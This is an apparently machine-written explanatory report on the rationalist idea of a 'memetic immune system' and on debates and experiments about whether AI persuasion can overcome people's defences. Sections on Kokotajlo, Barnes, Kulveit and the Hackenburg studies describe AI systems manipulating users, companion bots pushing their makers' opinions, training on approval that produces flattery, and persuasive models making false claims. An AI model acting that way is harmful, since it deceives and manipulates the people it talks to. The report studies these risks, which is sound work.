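# The memetic immune system and AI-optimized persuasion

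## What rationalist writers mean by a memetic immune system

A memetic immune system is the set of habits, blind spots and social norms that limit how contagious or persuasive ideas affect people. The phrase is associated with LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and it compares ideas to germs. Ideas spread from person to person and some do damage, yet most people who encounter a dangerous idea carry on much as before. Writers on the forum now apply the phrase to AI. Some fear that AI systems will produce arguments and slogans persuasive enough to overcome these defenses, while others expect the defenses to hold. Which side is right depends partly on what the defenses are, and the two essays that most shaped the idea, by Phil Goetz and Scott Alexander, describe different ones.

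### Memes, LessWrong and memetic hazards

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for an idea, phrase or practice that spreads as people copy it from one another. Ignacio Gonzalez, in *A Memetic Analysis of Narratives & Conspiracies*, thinks the word's later use for captioned joke pictures has trivialized a useful concept. Dawkins's essay *Viruses of the Mind* (1991) compares the spread of ideas to infection. It says a virus needs surroundings that readily copy information accurately and readily obey the instructions it contains. Cells and computers do both, and human minds do both to a lesser degree. Dawkins compares crazes for yo-yos and hula hoops in schools to measles outbreaks, and children, who readily believe what adults tell them, to patients with immune deficiencies, who catch infections that a healthy adult would resist. Memes can help people, harm them or make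 no difference, as Susan Blackmore points out in *Gene and Meme*, because usefulness is only one of the reasons an idea can spread. The comparison with an immune system also predates LessWrong. A 1994 notebook entry, *"Intellectual immune systems" or "intellectual self-defense"*, used it for the ability to recognize a bad idea.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set up LessWrong in 2009 to study systematic errors in human thinking and to practise avoiding them. Its regulars call themselves rationalists. Many of them prize what they call taking ideas seriously, which means that if an argument looks sound, one should believe its conclusion and live accordingly, even if others find that odd. Goetz's essay was provocative to this audience because it defended leaving ideas alone. One early commenter on the essay offered the founders of the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with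 the dangers of AI, as the community's own example of taking ideas seriously. Many people enjoy stories about saving the world and say that every life counts equally, but the founders acted on it, and almost everyone else thought them weird.

A memetic hazard is an idea that harms the people who take it in, or leads them to harm others. The LessWrong post *Why you don't believe in Xhosa prophecies* gives a historical example. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that told her people to kill their cattle and destroy their stored grain. In return, the dead would come back to life with better cattle and drive out the British colonizers. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 animals, and famine followed.

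The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term, "information hazard", has a different meaning. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition excludes Nongqawuse's prophecy, which was false, but includes correct instructions for building a nuclear weapon, even though most readers would find them dull and none would be converted by them. The two categories overlap when a true idea harms the person who learns it. Some writers on the forum reserve "memetic hazard" for information that harms the person who knows it, while others want it to include catchy falsehoods. The research group Convergence Analysis published an explainer, *What are information hazards*, partly to clear up such misconceptions, and it stresses that Bostrom's term applies only to true information.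 The same group later proposed another term, ["memetic downside risks"], for harms that come from the way ideas replicate, mutate and undergo selection.

### Goetz: beliefs that people hold and do not act on

*Reason as memetic immune disorder* (Goetz, 2009) begins with a book by A. J. Jacobs, who spent a year trying to follow every commandment in the Bible. Many turned out to be impossible, illegal or embarrassing, such as the duty to stone adulterers. Between a third and a half of Americans call the Bible the word of God, yet hardly any seem troubled by such commandments. Goetz argues that people who grow up with a religion learn to wall off its awkward parts, explain them away or forget them, and that their congregation reaches an unspoken agreement about which parts members may ignore.

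Converts have not learned the agreement. Goetz grew up hearing missionaries' stories about new Christians in remote places who read the Bible for the first time and did what it seemed to require. Some refused to let female missionaries teach them. Others decided that everyone in the village must confess every sin against everyone else. The missionaries' audience laughed at how naive the converts were, though they were only taking the Bible literally.

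Goetz then generalizes that every culture carries some dangerous memes, along with "antibodies", the attitudes and practices that stop people from acting on them. European culture had nearly two thousand years to develop antibodies to Christianity. Antibodies are often illogical, because they keep people from drawing conclusions that really do follow from their beliefs. For example, believing in scripture is inconsistent with habitually ignoring half of it. Someone who learns to reason better and starts removing inconsistencies may drop the belief, which does no harm. But they may instead notice only the habit and drop that, leaving nothing to hold the belief back. Removing one error can therefore leave a person worse off, and intelligent people can arrive at foolish ideas that would never occur to anyone else.

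A later post, *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017), describes the mechanism in terms of logic. Someone who holds two beliefs, P and Q, in separate compartments can be badly wrong about P without any effect on Q. Once they conclude that P implies Q, a mistake about P forces a mistake about Q. A commenter correctly replied that implication also works in the other direction, so a careful reasoner who finds Q absurd can go back and reject P. This helps only if the person recognizes Q as absurd, which is close to one of Goetz's suggested safeguards, treating revulsion at a conclusion as a warning.

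Calling these blind spots antibodies makes some of them sound healthier than they are. Goetz's secular example is the American norm that all people are equal. For a long time, people who believed in it had blind spots so large that they did not free slaves or let women vote. Removing those blind spots was one of the better things Americans ever did. A belief can be dangerous to the existing order and still be right, and the essay offers only caution and gut feeling for telling such beliefs from dangerous ones that are wrong.

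The first commenter offered another explanation for the evidence about converts. Being born into a religion takes no effort, but converting as an adult is a drastic step that already requires zeal, so converts would be zealous even if they didn't lack antibodies. The two explanations make different predictions. If converts are zealous because they lack a community's unspoken agreement, those who join an old, relaxed congregation should calm down as they pick it up, and people who convert as a whole village, or in order to marry, should be literal-minded too. If selection explains the zeal, individual converts should stay zealous, and people who converted for convenience should show little zeal. Goetz offers anecdotes that fit both explanations. Another commenter doubted that converts are especially radical, and cited Augustine and the geneticist Francis Collins, who both converted as adults,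 as counterexamples.

Several other readers questioned the word "illogical". They pointed out that Christian churches openly teach that Christ's death released believers from the old law, and that Orthodox Jews have detailed rules about when each commandment applies. Converts can look up these exemptions in written doctrine.

Goetz had described a talk by an assistant of the Dalai Lama who seemed baffled when listeners took a belief from one context and asked what it implied in another. The objection most relevant to this report came from a commenter, who thought this looked like ordinary human behavior. People leave nearly all inferences undrawn, the commenter argued, so it is a mistake to single out a few undrawn ones and call them antibodies. Goetz conceded that "antibodies" was a vague metaphor for anything that blocks or sidetracks a dangerous chain of reasoning, whether an active response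 or a mere failure to connect two beliefs. The distinction matters because defenses that a culture built against particular old memes would not protect it against a new one, as with the first Christians in a remote village, while general inertia would slow a new idea as much as an old one, whether a person or an AI composed it.

Goetz also cites evidence about terrorism but misreports it. The essay's theory is that radical Islam comes from Muslims who studied in the West, picked up the habit of seeking consistency, and applied it to the Koran. As support, Goetz states that over half of 75 terrorists had gone to a Western college and that only 9% had attended madrassas, the Muslim religious schools. The figures come from *The Madrassa Myth* (2005), a New York Times article by Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey. It reports that 53% had attended college, but that figure includes colleges anywhere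 in the world and covers the four attacks with the fullest records. Nine of the 75 men (12%) had attended madrassas, and all nine took part in the 2002 Bali bombing.

Part of the article fits Goetz's idea, since the pilots and secondary planners of the September 11 attacks had all studied at Western universities. But Bergen and Pandey also give a more practical explanation for why attackers are educated, which is that madrassas do not teach the technical and linguistic skills such attacks require. Organizers who need men able to live in Germany and fly an airliner will find them among graduates, whether or not the graduates' cultural immunity has weakened. A commenter added that the theory is hard to reconcile with the fatwa against Salman Rushdie and with blasphemy laws. Goetz's mechanism may still operate in some people, but the terrorism figures are not evidence for it.

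### Alexander: arguments that people cannot judge

Scott Alexander (2013), a psychiatrist and one of the community's most widely read essayists, recounts in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* how a friend complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing a valid argument when they heard one. Alexander agreed at first, but some hours later he decided that the skill would be a disaster for most people.

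The reason came from books Alexander read when he was young. One was Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory that rearranges the chronology of the ancient world. He found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct too, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on through several rounds. This ended only when he read other cranks, whose cases each seemed overwhelming but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit, for example. At least some of these theories had to be false, so Alexander's sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history. The sensible course was to accept what professors of archaeology believe and stop weighing the arguments. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failure, and *epistemic* learned helplessness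 is giving up on arguments one knows one cannot judge.

Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian action, the one that follows from the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The essay gives no figures, but an example with invented ones shows how this works. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 strange historical theories (5%) are true, and that a reader with some ability to judge finds the case for a true theory convincing 90% of the time and the case for a false one 30% of the time. The reader will find 45 true theories convincing (90% of 50) and 285 false ones (30% of 950). Of these 330 theories, 45 are true, so a convincing case should raise the reader's probability that a theory is true from 5% to about 14%.

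A reader who cannot judge the arguments finds 90% of them convincing, whether the theory is true or false. That reader is convinced by 45 true theories and 855 false ones, so a theory that convinces them has a 45 in 900, or 5%, chance of being true, the same as before they heard the argument. In general, however dazzling an argument feels, the odds after hearing it equal the odds before multiplied by the rate at which true theories sound convincing divided by the rate at which false ones do. That ratio is three in the first case and one in the second.

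A convincing argument can even be evidence against its conclusion. If people with false theories polish them harder, so that false cases convince 90% of the time and true ones only 60%, then 30 true theories and 855 false ones will convince the reader, and a convincing case should lower belief to a little over 3%. But the calculation does not justify Alexander's stronger wording, a refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. A reader who began at 5% should stay at 5%, which is still a slight possibility and sometimes worth acting on. The calculation also takes the starting figure as given. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology does *not* work sounds weird, and there the same policy will protect belief in astrology.

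Of the 50 true theories, 45 came with a convincing case, and the helpless reader rejected all 45 along with the 855 false ones. Alexander concedes that people who never develop the habit, though more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In a passage of the original essay that is missing from the slightly edited 2019 repost, he could not decide whether a book attacking mainstream nutrition science was another Velikovsky or proof that the establishment deserved no trust. A law student commenting on the repost gave an example of stubbornness leading to the right answer. When the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in *Buck v. Bell*, nearly everyone had excellent arguments for eugenics, and the one dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything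 else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he dissented out of this sort of helplessness or on principle.

Several early readers replied that the policy suits only fields a reader cannot judge, and that there are fewer of those than Alexander implied. A commenter called celandine13 described a routine for odd claims: check Wikipedia, read one scholarly paper, then read more and ask experts if the question is still open and interesting. A layperson can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, or whether a theory needs five separate things to be true at once. In terms of the calculation, an afternoon of checking moves the reader's ratio from one towards three. Chris Hallquist, another commenter, had read through the disputes over creationism and found that it becomes clear who is right after enough replies and counter-replies.

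Alexander replied that creationism is an unusually easy case because a community of experts rebuts it point by point, while historians seldom bother with pseudohistorians. When studies conflict, people also still have to choose which to trust. Alexander, too, claims to trust personal judgment in most matters, and to withhold it only from notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields. The main disagreement is about what other people should do. Alexander writes that 99% of people, 99% of the time, do better not to take ideas seriously. A commenter named komponisto thought ordinary people were already too cautious, and would have accepted some extra homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for more independent thought. Alexander expected many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person improved, though neither of them had data.

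### Two defenses under one name

Goetz and Alexander describe two different defenses. Goetz's churchgoers believe that the Bible is the word of God but do not stone anyone. Their defense blocks action, and it fails when someone becomes more consistent. Alexander's reader of Velikovsky admits that the argument makes complete sense but does not accept the conclusion, a defense that fails when someone becomes too confident of their own judgment. Alexander's essay does not always separate the two. He observes that nobody can coherently refute certain philosophical puzzles, such as the argument that we live in a computer simulation, and that nobody lives by their conclusions either, which could be a failure to believe or a failure to act.

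Members of the community have noticed that the term is unclear. LessWrong's page *Memetic Immune System* collects posts on the topic, and its entire definition is a quotation from Goetz. The page's revision history on the AI Alignment Forum attributes the quotation to an edit by a user called Multicore in August 2020. One commenter on the forum had never managed to make the concept useful, could not see how the posts under the label related to one another, and asked for a description that used the phrase in a sentence. The people who replied disagreed about what it meant. One proposed that the system is whatever admits or rejects new memes and kills old ones, with reason as one of its parts. Another called it the defense of the passions *against* reason. A third suggested just saying "common sense".

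Sorting the defenses below by where they act removes much of the confusion between different claims. This ordering does not come from Goetz or Alexander.

| Point | What the defense prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Listening | Refusing to hear a new theory of the Bronze Age |
| Acceptance | Believing | Granting that the theory sounds right and keeping one's old view |
| Action | Acting on the belief | A congregation's tacit agreement about which commandments to skip |
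| Transmission | Passing the idea on | A forum's rule against posting dangerous information |

The last example is a real one from LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page, which invites discussion of the phenomenon and asks people not to post actual hazards. An idea doesn't have to pass the four points in order. People repeat rumors they don't believe, and a child can take up the hula hoop without having an opinion about it. A failure at one point also doesn't determine what happens at the next, as with Goetz's churchgoers, who had accepted the dangerous meme completely.

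The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. A survey that records people's opinions before and after they read a message measures acceptance. It doesn't show whether they would have read the message outside the study, or whether they would act on it afterwards. Inoculation research, which warns people in advance about manipulative techniques, also mainly concerns acceptance, as does the LessWrong writer Wei Dai's worry about arguments made by AI.

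## The arguments over whether AI will overwhelm these defenses

Wei Dai imagines a system that takes any conclusion, even a moral one, and a description of the audience, then returns the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Dai expects that once such systems exist, nobody will be able to join a discussion without risking that someone hijacks their values. Dai's list of unusual ways that AI could end in disaster also includes memetic warfare that "makes all humans effectively insane".

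Dai's system could make a false conclusion sound as convincing as a true one, which would leave every reader as unable to judge arguments as the reader of strange historical theories in the earlier example. Epistemic learned helplessness would still protect people, but they would need it on nearly every subject, and they would also stop learning from good arguments.

### Tools that learn faster than people do

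Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quotes both of Dai's remarks and asks how close the world might come to them. A persuasion tool is technology that helps its user change what other people believe or do. Kokotajlo's examples include software for testing and targeting ads, algorithms that choose what people read, and a "coach" that analyzes a conversation and suggests what to say next. Most of these existed in weak form in 2020, and people were also getting better at resisting them. Kokotajlo's main question was whether the tools or people's resistance to them would improve faster.

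Kokotajlo bets on the tools mainly because they improve along with AI and data collection, both of which were advancing rapidly. Another reason is that the tools get better feedback than past propagandists did. People protect themselves partly by learning to recognize old tricks, and those propagandists were slow to find new ones because they had only delayed and noisy signs of what worked. A tool with access to millions of conversations can learn constantly. It could also perfect roundabout strategies that no human has the data to refine. In Kokotajlo's invented example, a tool discovers that people in a certain group get flustered when it challenges them to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness. If it then responds sympathetically and changes the subject, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% otherwise.

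Small improvements could also matter. Kokotajlo calls a 10% higher replication rate for a meme "a big deal". He doesn't work through the arithmetic, but the obvious reason is compounding. If each new holder of an idea passes it to an average of R new people, one person leads to R to the power *n* new holders after *n* rounds of copying. Raising R by 10% multiplies that number by 1.1 to the power *n*, which is about 6.7 after 20 rounds.

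The effect of a 6.7-fold increase depends on R. Suppose 1,000 people hold an idea with an R of 0.95. The 20th round brings in about 360 new people, and the idea is dying out. A 10% boost raises R to 1.045, so the 20th round brings in about 2,400 people and the number is still growing. An idea with an R of 0.8 dies out even with the boost, which only raises the 20th round from about 12 people to 78. The tool therefore makes the most difference to ideas that were already close to sustaining themselves.

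The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts all 20 rounds, that there are always enough people who haven't yet met the idea, and that rival ideas get no similar help. If people learned to recognize the technique and the advantage halved each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the boosted idea's lead would level off at about 21%. The large figure appears only if people's defenses fail to adapt, so compounding can't show that AI will defeat them.

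Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, rejects a further assumption, that people pass the idea on intact. In *The Function of Reason* (2017), he argues that listeners take what is relevant to them from a message and build something of their own with it. For example, someone who copies a friend's apple pie usually ends up making it their own way. An argument that an AI has tuned to persuade might lose that tuning the first time a person retells it. The objection is weaker against tools that address each person directly, because they don't depend on retelling.

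Kokotajlo expects ideologies to use these tools to win converts and keep existing members. The largest would have the most money and data, so he predicted a world with fewer and stronger ideologies. A reader replied that the number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would be enough to ruin debate, and Kokotajlo agreed that he might have been wrong to emphasize the number. Defenses at the point of attention would not protect people who use the tools on themselves to become more faithful to what they already believe, which Kokotajlo said many would do willingly.

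Kokotajlo labeled the essay speculation. He expected gradual progress, improving defenses and a modest decline in society's ability to reason collectively, and did not think AI was likely to drive the world insane. He gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Even a modest decline worried him because it would come just when society needed to notice and solve the problems AI creates.

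### Persuasion and personal time

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes is more skeptical about the persuasion that already exists. Barnes notes that political canvassing has small effects if any, and that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Most propaganda studies that found an effect measured it at one or two percentage points of the vote. But many of these studies looked at brief exposure, sometimes minutes of television a week. Barnes guesses that friends and partners influence people much more, though good data are scarce. They also spend far more time with a person than any campaign could pay for. An AI companion could spend that much time with millions of people at once, so it might have large effects even if it were no more persuasive per hour than a human.

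Persuasion is also easy to train for. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI and then report their opinions. That is five million hours, or 2,500 years of full-time work for one canvasser. Training an AI to give correct explanations is harder, because experts have to check each one. A company that trains its product on customer approval may therefore end up with a system that tells people what they want to hear, even if nobody there meant to persuade anyone. Barnes concedes that opinions reported right after a chat may not last or reflect what people really believe, so the AI could learn to produce agreement without changing anyone's behavior.

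Barnes defined three capabilities and estimated the odds of each. Each counts as achieved if it has about a 50% chance of producing the described result in a given person.

| Capability | What success would look like | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | Someone is told that an AI avatar may lie and show fake videos, and talks to it for as long as they like. For the next few days they trust it over other sources. | 15% |
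| Companion bot | After some months, the person has an emotional bond with an AI persona. It influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its makers control which opinions it expresses. | 30% |
| Assistant bot | The AI is reliable on everyday matters that the person can check, so they turn to it over their friends on matters they can't check and let it filter their news. | 30% |

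These odds are Barnes's estimate of the chance that about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in AI, could produce such systems at least a year before AI learned to make long-term strategic plans. Once AI could do that, Barnes thought, the bigger danger would be AI systems seeking power, with manipulation as one of their methods. Someone who expected strategic AI to arrive early would therefore give low odds even if they were certain that persuasive AI was possible. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up" and rated the threat as perhaps ten times smaller than that of misaligned AI.

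Unlike Dai's argument machine, the two bots get around the defenses without winning an argument with a wary listener, because the user has already accepted them for company or help with daily life. The highly competent persuader has to succeed after an explicit warning, which may be why Barnes gave it half the odds.

A commenter on Barnes's post thought that even these scenarios were more exotic than the danger required. The commenter imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubling the effect of partisan media. If an hour a week of such content had moved people two percentile points along the political spectrum, it would now move them four. The commenter considered that world very dangerous, even without charming chatbots. Neither Barnes nor the commenter had measured the two-point effect, and the commenter wanted research on how the cost of censorship and the power of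 propaganda had changed over history.

### Memes that nobody designs

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) describes how dangerous ideas about AI could also spread without anyone planning it. Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as good. Kulveit expects this tension to favor any idea that relieves it. People recombine ideas they have heard, share the results and repeat whatever catches on. Over many repetitions, this works like a search for the most comforting story, whether or not it is true. Some of the ideas they can draw on are already circulating, such as the idea that AIs are humanity's children or that nobody can stop progress.

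Chatbots could add to this process. Users who bond with a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious may protect and spread it, so Kulveit expects such personas to multiply in unmoderated spaces, along with ideas about AI rights and human-AI partnership. AI companies counteract this because they want their products to seem harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear.

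This account would be hard to prove wrong, because it predicts that some comforting belief will spread but not which one. Kulveit lists other beliefs that relieve the same tension, such as that it is better if the good guys build advanced AI first, and calls successionism one of the less common results. A comforting belief can also be true, and Kulveit offers separate reasons for rejecting successionism. Kulveit hopes that knowing about the process will act as a "weak antibody", making people suspicious of ideas about AI that conveniently make them the hero. Goetz had suggested treating revulsion at a conclusion as a warning, and Kulveit would treat relief as one too.

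### Why the defenses might hold

If a short conversation with a stranger could easily change what people do, strangers would have exploited this long ago. Barnes accepts this argument despite being worried about AI persuasion. Human evolution probably favored both skill at manipulating others and the ability to resist manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to find.

Sperber and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier build the same point into a theory of why people reason. People often accept what someone they trust tells them. When trust isn't enough, the speaker can offer an argument, which the listener can judge on its merits. Sperber rejects some readers' interpretation that reasoning evolved for manipulating others, which he says makes no evolutionary sense. If arguments had benefited only the speaker, people would have stopped listening to them, and speakers would have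 had no reason to make them. On this account, people routinely check both the source and the claim, and a persuasive AI would have to pass both checks.

These checks developed against human persuaders, and some may not work against AI. One commenter on the forum observed that a person who writes a 600-word reply to a question has obviously made an effort, which is a reason to trust them, but an AI can write at any length without effort. The commenter wondered whether people would stop being impressed once they knew the writer was an AI. If so, labeling AI text might restore some of the lost protection.

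Another LessWrong writer, Benquo, asked whether most people already live in the world that Dai fears. For them, taking arguments at face value may be a security risk, so they may dismiss fancy arguments and judge whether the speaker seems friendly, using signs of group membership that are hard to fake. If Benquo is right, Dai's argument machine would have little effect on most people. It would work best on those who take pride in following arguments wherever they lead, many of whom use LessWrong. But Barnes considers language models great at mimicking markers of identity, and a companion bot would have months to seem friendly, so judging the speaker would still leave people exposed to one they have come to like.

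Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who also writes on the forum, doubts that anyone, human or otherwise, has extraordinary persuasive talent. Famous politicians rise to power once or twice and seldom repeat their success in a different political setting, which suggests they were the right person at the right time. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Beyond a fairly low level of skill, success in sales depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Gietelink Oldenziel explains this by arguing that some activities leave more room for skill than others, with almost none in tic-tac-toe and a great deal in chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, but persuasion takes place in a noisy social world where people resist, so even a very intelligent persuader may soon reach the limit of what skill can achieve.

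Other participants in that discussion were not convinced. One agreed that no single message could sway everybody, but expected AI to do much better with individuals, because so much data about each person is available. Another cited Lyndon Johnson as a politician of plainly extraordinary talent. The evidence about sales could also support either side. If success comes from finding the right audience and trying many times, an AI with ordinary skill could still outsell every human, because it can search through millions of people and keep trying indefinitely.

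*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly argues against the skeptics that AI would not need to be far more persuasive than humans. Lenin and Hitler had only human abilities, and they took over countries. An AI could support many ambitious people at once and put more effort behind those who made progress, so it would not have to pick the winner in advance. The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought society differs from software because a hacker can break into a computer from one minute to the next, whereas people notice when strange things happen, adapt, and push back.

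The friend's objection still has force, because a list of successful dictators leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and the essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. Its other evidence is "AI psychosis", a label for cases in which people become deluded during long conversations with a chatbot, sometimes wrecking their lives. These cases show that a chatbot can influence what people do as well as what they believe. But the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average, as the essay acknowledges, and they had chosen to keep talking.

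### Whether the defenses can improve

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that some values spread more easily than others in any technological setting, so the problem is not about AI. Those values are probably already common, and somebody in every conflict has a reason to promote them. An AI that tried to persuade humanity to value only paperclips would lose to rivals promoting more attractive values. New technology can change which values are attractive, but so can better education or anything else that changes how people argue. On this view, people should ask whether they are happy with the values that win.

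Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, but thought that technology might change faster than the competition between ideas could settle. He also noted that persuasion affects both beliefs and values. Reality sometimes corrects false beliefs, but it is less clear what would correct bad values. The reader's argument makes the paperclip scenario less plausible, but it does little to address Kokotajlo's main concern, because the ideologies he worries about are already attractive.

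Dai challenged Kokotajlo's repeated assurance that defenses would improve, and asked which defenses he had in mind. Dai could think of only two that would work in the long run. One was AI that could tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones and filter out the latter. The other was to retreat into a circle of trusted people and AIs and block all outside communication.

The filter is difficult to build because somebody has to know what makes an argument correct, and people largely agree on this in mathematics but not in philosophy or ethics. Dai therefore wants research on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what counts as doing it well, and would pause AI development for decades if necessary to complete it. A critic doubted that any answer could win general agreement, because many people would judge a theory of good reasoning by whether it supported what they already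 believed. Closed circles would keep out good arguments along with manipulative ones, and Barnes lists isolated groups that can no longer cooperate among the worst results of AI persuasion.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Dai about the long run, but thought there were more immediate obstacles. For the short run he suggested debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, though he wasn't confident it would work. He also mentioned Wikipedia and the searchable record of past online conversations as technologies that had already helped people reason together, and hoped for others that nobody had thought of yet. Barnes had a more definite plan, a version of Dai's filter in which people would come to rely on truthful AI assistants before persuasive AI became powerful. The assistants could then screen out manipulation. If persuasive AI came first, its owners could take over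 any later effort to certify which systems were truthful.

Experiments can test several of the claims that divide the two sides, though not whether metaphilosophy is solvable. If Gietelink Oldenziel is right about the limits of persuasive skill, AI should do little better than skilled humans at changing minds, while Kokotajlo's argument about feedback implies that it will surpass them. Lasting ideological control would also require the effect to persist after the conversation ends and change what people do. It matters a great deal whether AI can persuade people who never sought it out, because users of companions and assistants, like the people in the psychosis cases, started the conversation themselves.

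## How well AI persuades people who have agreed to talk

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to chat with an AI and ask for their opinion before and after. The payment removes the defense at the point of attention, so the experiments mainly test whether people accept what the AI says and, in a few cases, whether they act on it.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group talked to ChatGPT about a neutral topic.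 The persuasive effect is how much more the people who heard the case moved than the comparison group did, which excludes any change from chatting with a machine or answering the same question twice.

Beating ordinary online workers would prove little, so the researchers also recruited people with a record of persuading others. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the best, hired canvassers from a fundraising firm at £140 an hour, and recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The top four persuaders in each of these groups won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus was larger the better they did relative to the AI. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about and were paid to research them, for an average of eight hours.

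Most of the debaters then came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point.

| Human persuaders | Background | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
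| 87 selected laypeople | The best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Included four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row understates how much the gap changed, because it compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over three experiments. In that experiment, the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which could be chance.

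AI also converted more of the people who initially opposed the position. Of those who talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

These results partly support Gietelink Oldenziel's view that persuasion leaves little room for skill. Elite debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than random online workers did, and individuals within each group barely differed. But the AI's average exceeded all 318 estimates for individual humans, so a persuader in a text chat can do better than the best of these humans did.

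### Why AI wins

The coached debaters matched the AI in one condition, when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over them then fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Without those limits, an AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The slowed AI still wrote somewhat more in total because its chats ran to more turns. It was apparently no better than a well-prepared human at choosing what to say. The chat platform also slowed the humans by blocking pasted text and by stopping them from typing while they waited for a reply, so campaign workers with prepared answers might close some of the gap.

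The researchers think the extra words matter because they carry more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. However, slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims.

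An earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested more possible causes. In it, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
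| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The reply-picking software is a small version of the feedback that worried Kokotajlo. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would move a listener most, then had it choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Kokotajlo was right that such tools can learn from conversations, and the technique is cheap enough for actors without a frontier model to use. We don't know how far the gains would continue with more data. Barnes imagined training on 30 million conversations, over 500 times as many as the researchers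 used.

Personal information helped much less than one of Gietelink Oldenziel's critics expected. The models received facts such as age and political party, and the person's own explanation of their view. A companion bot would learn far more over several months, so the result does not rule out Barnes's scenario.

More persuasive AI was usually less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share for the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to persuade people by giving information. The false claims may be a side effect of having to keep producing facts after the good ones run out. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the model's share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

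The instruction to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on seven models with 19,145 participants, who discussed the US minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants, and measured how much a chat raised the share of people who took the AI's side. The instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17 points to 20 and Grok 4 from 10 to 14, though both gains were within the margin of error. Averaged over all the models, the instruction made no clear difference.

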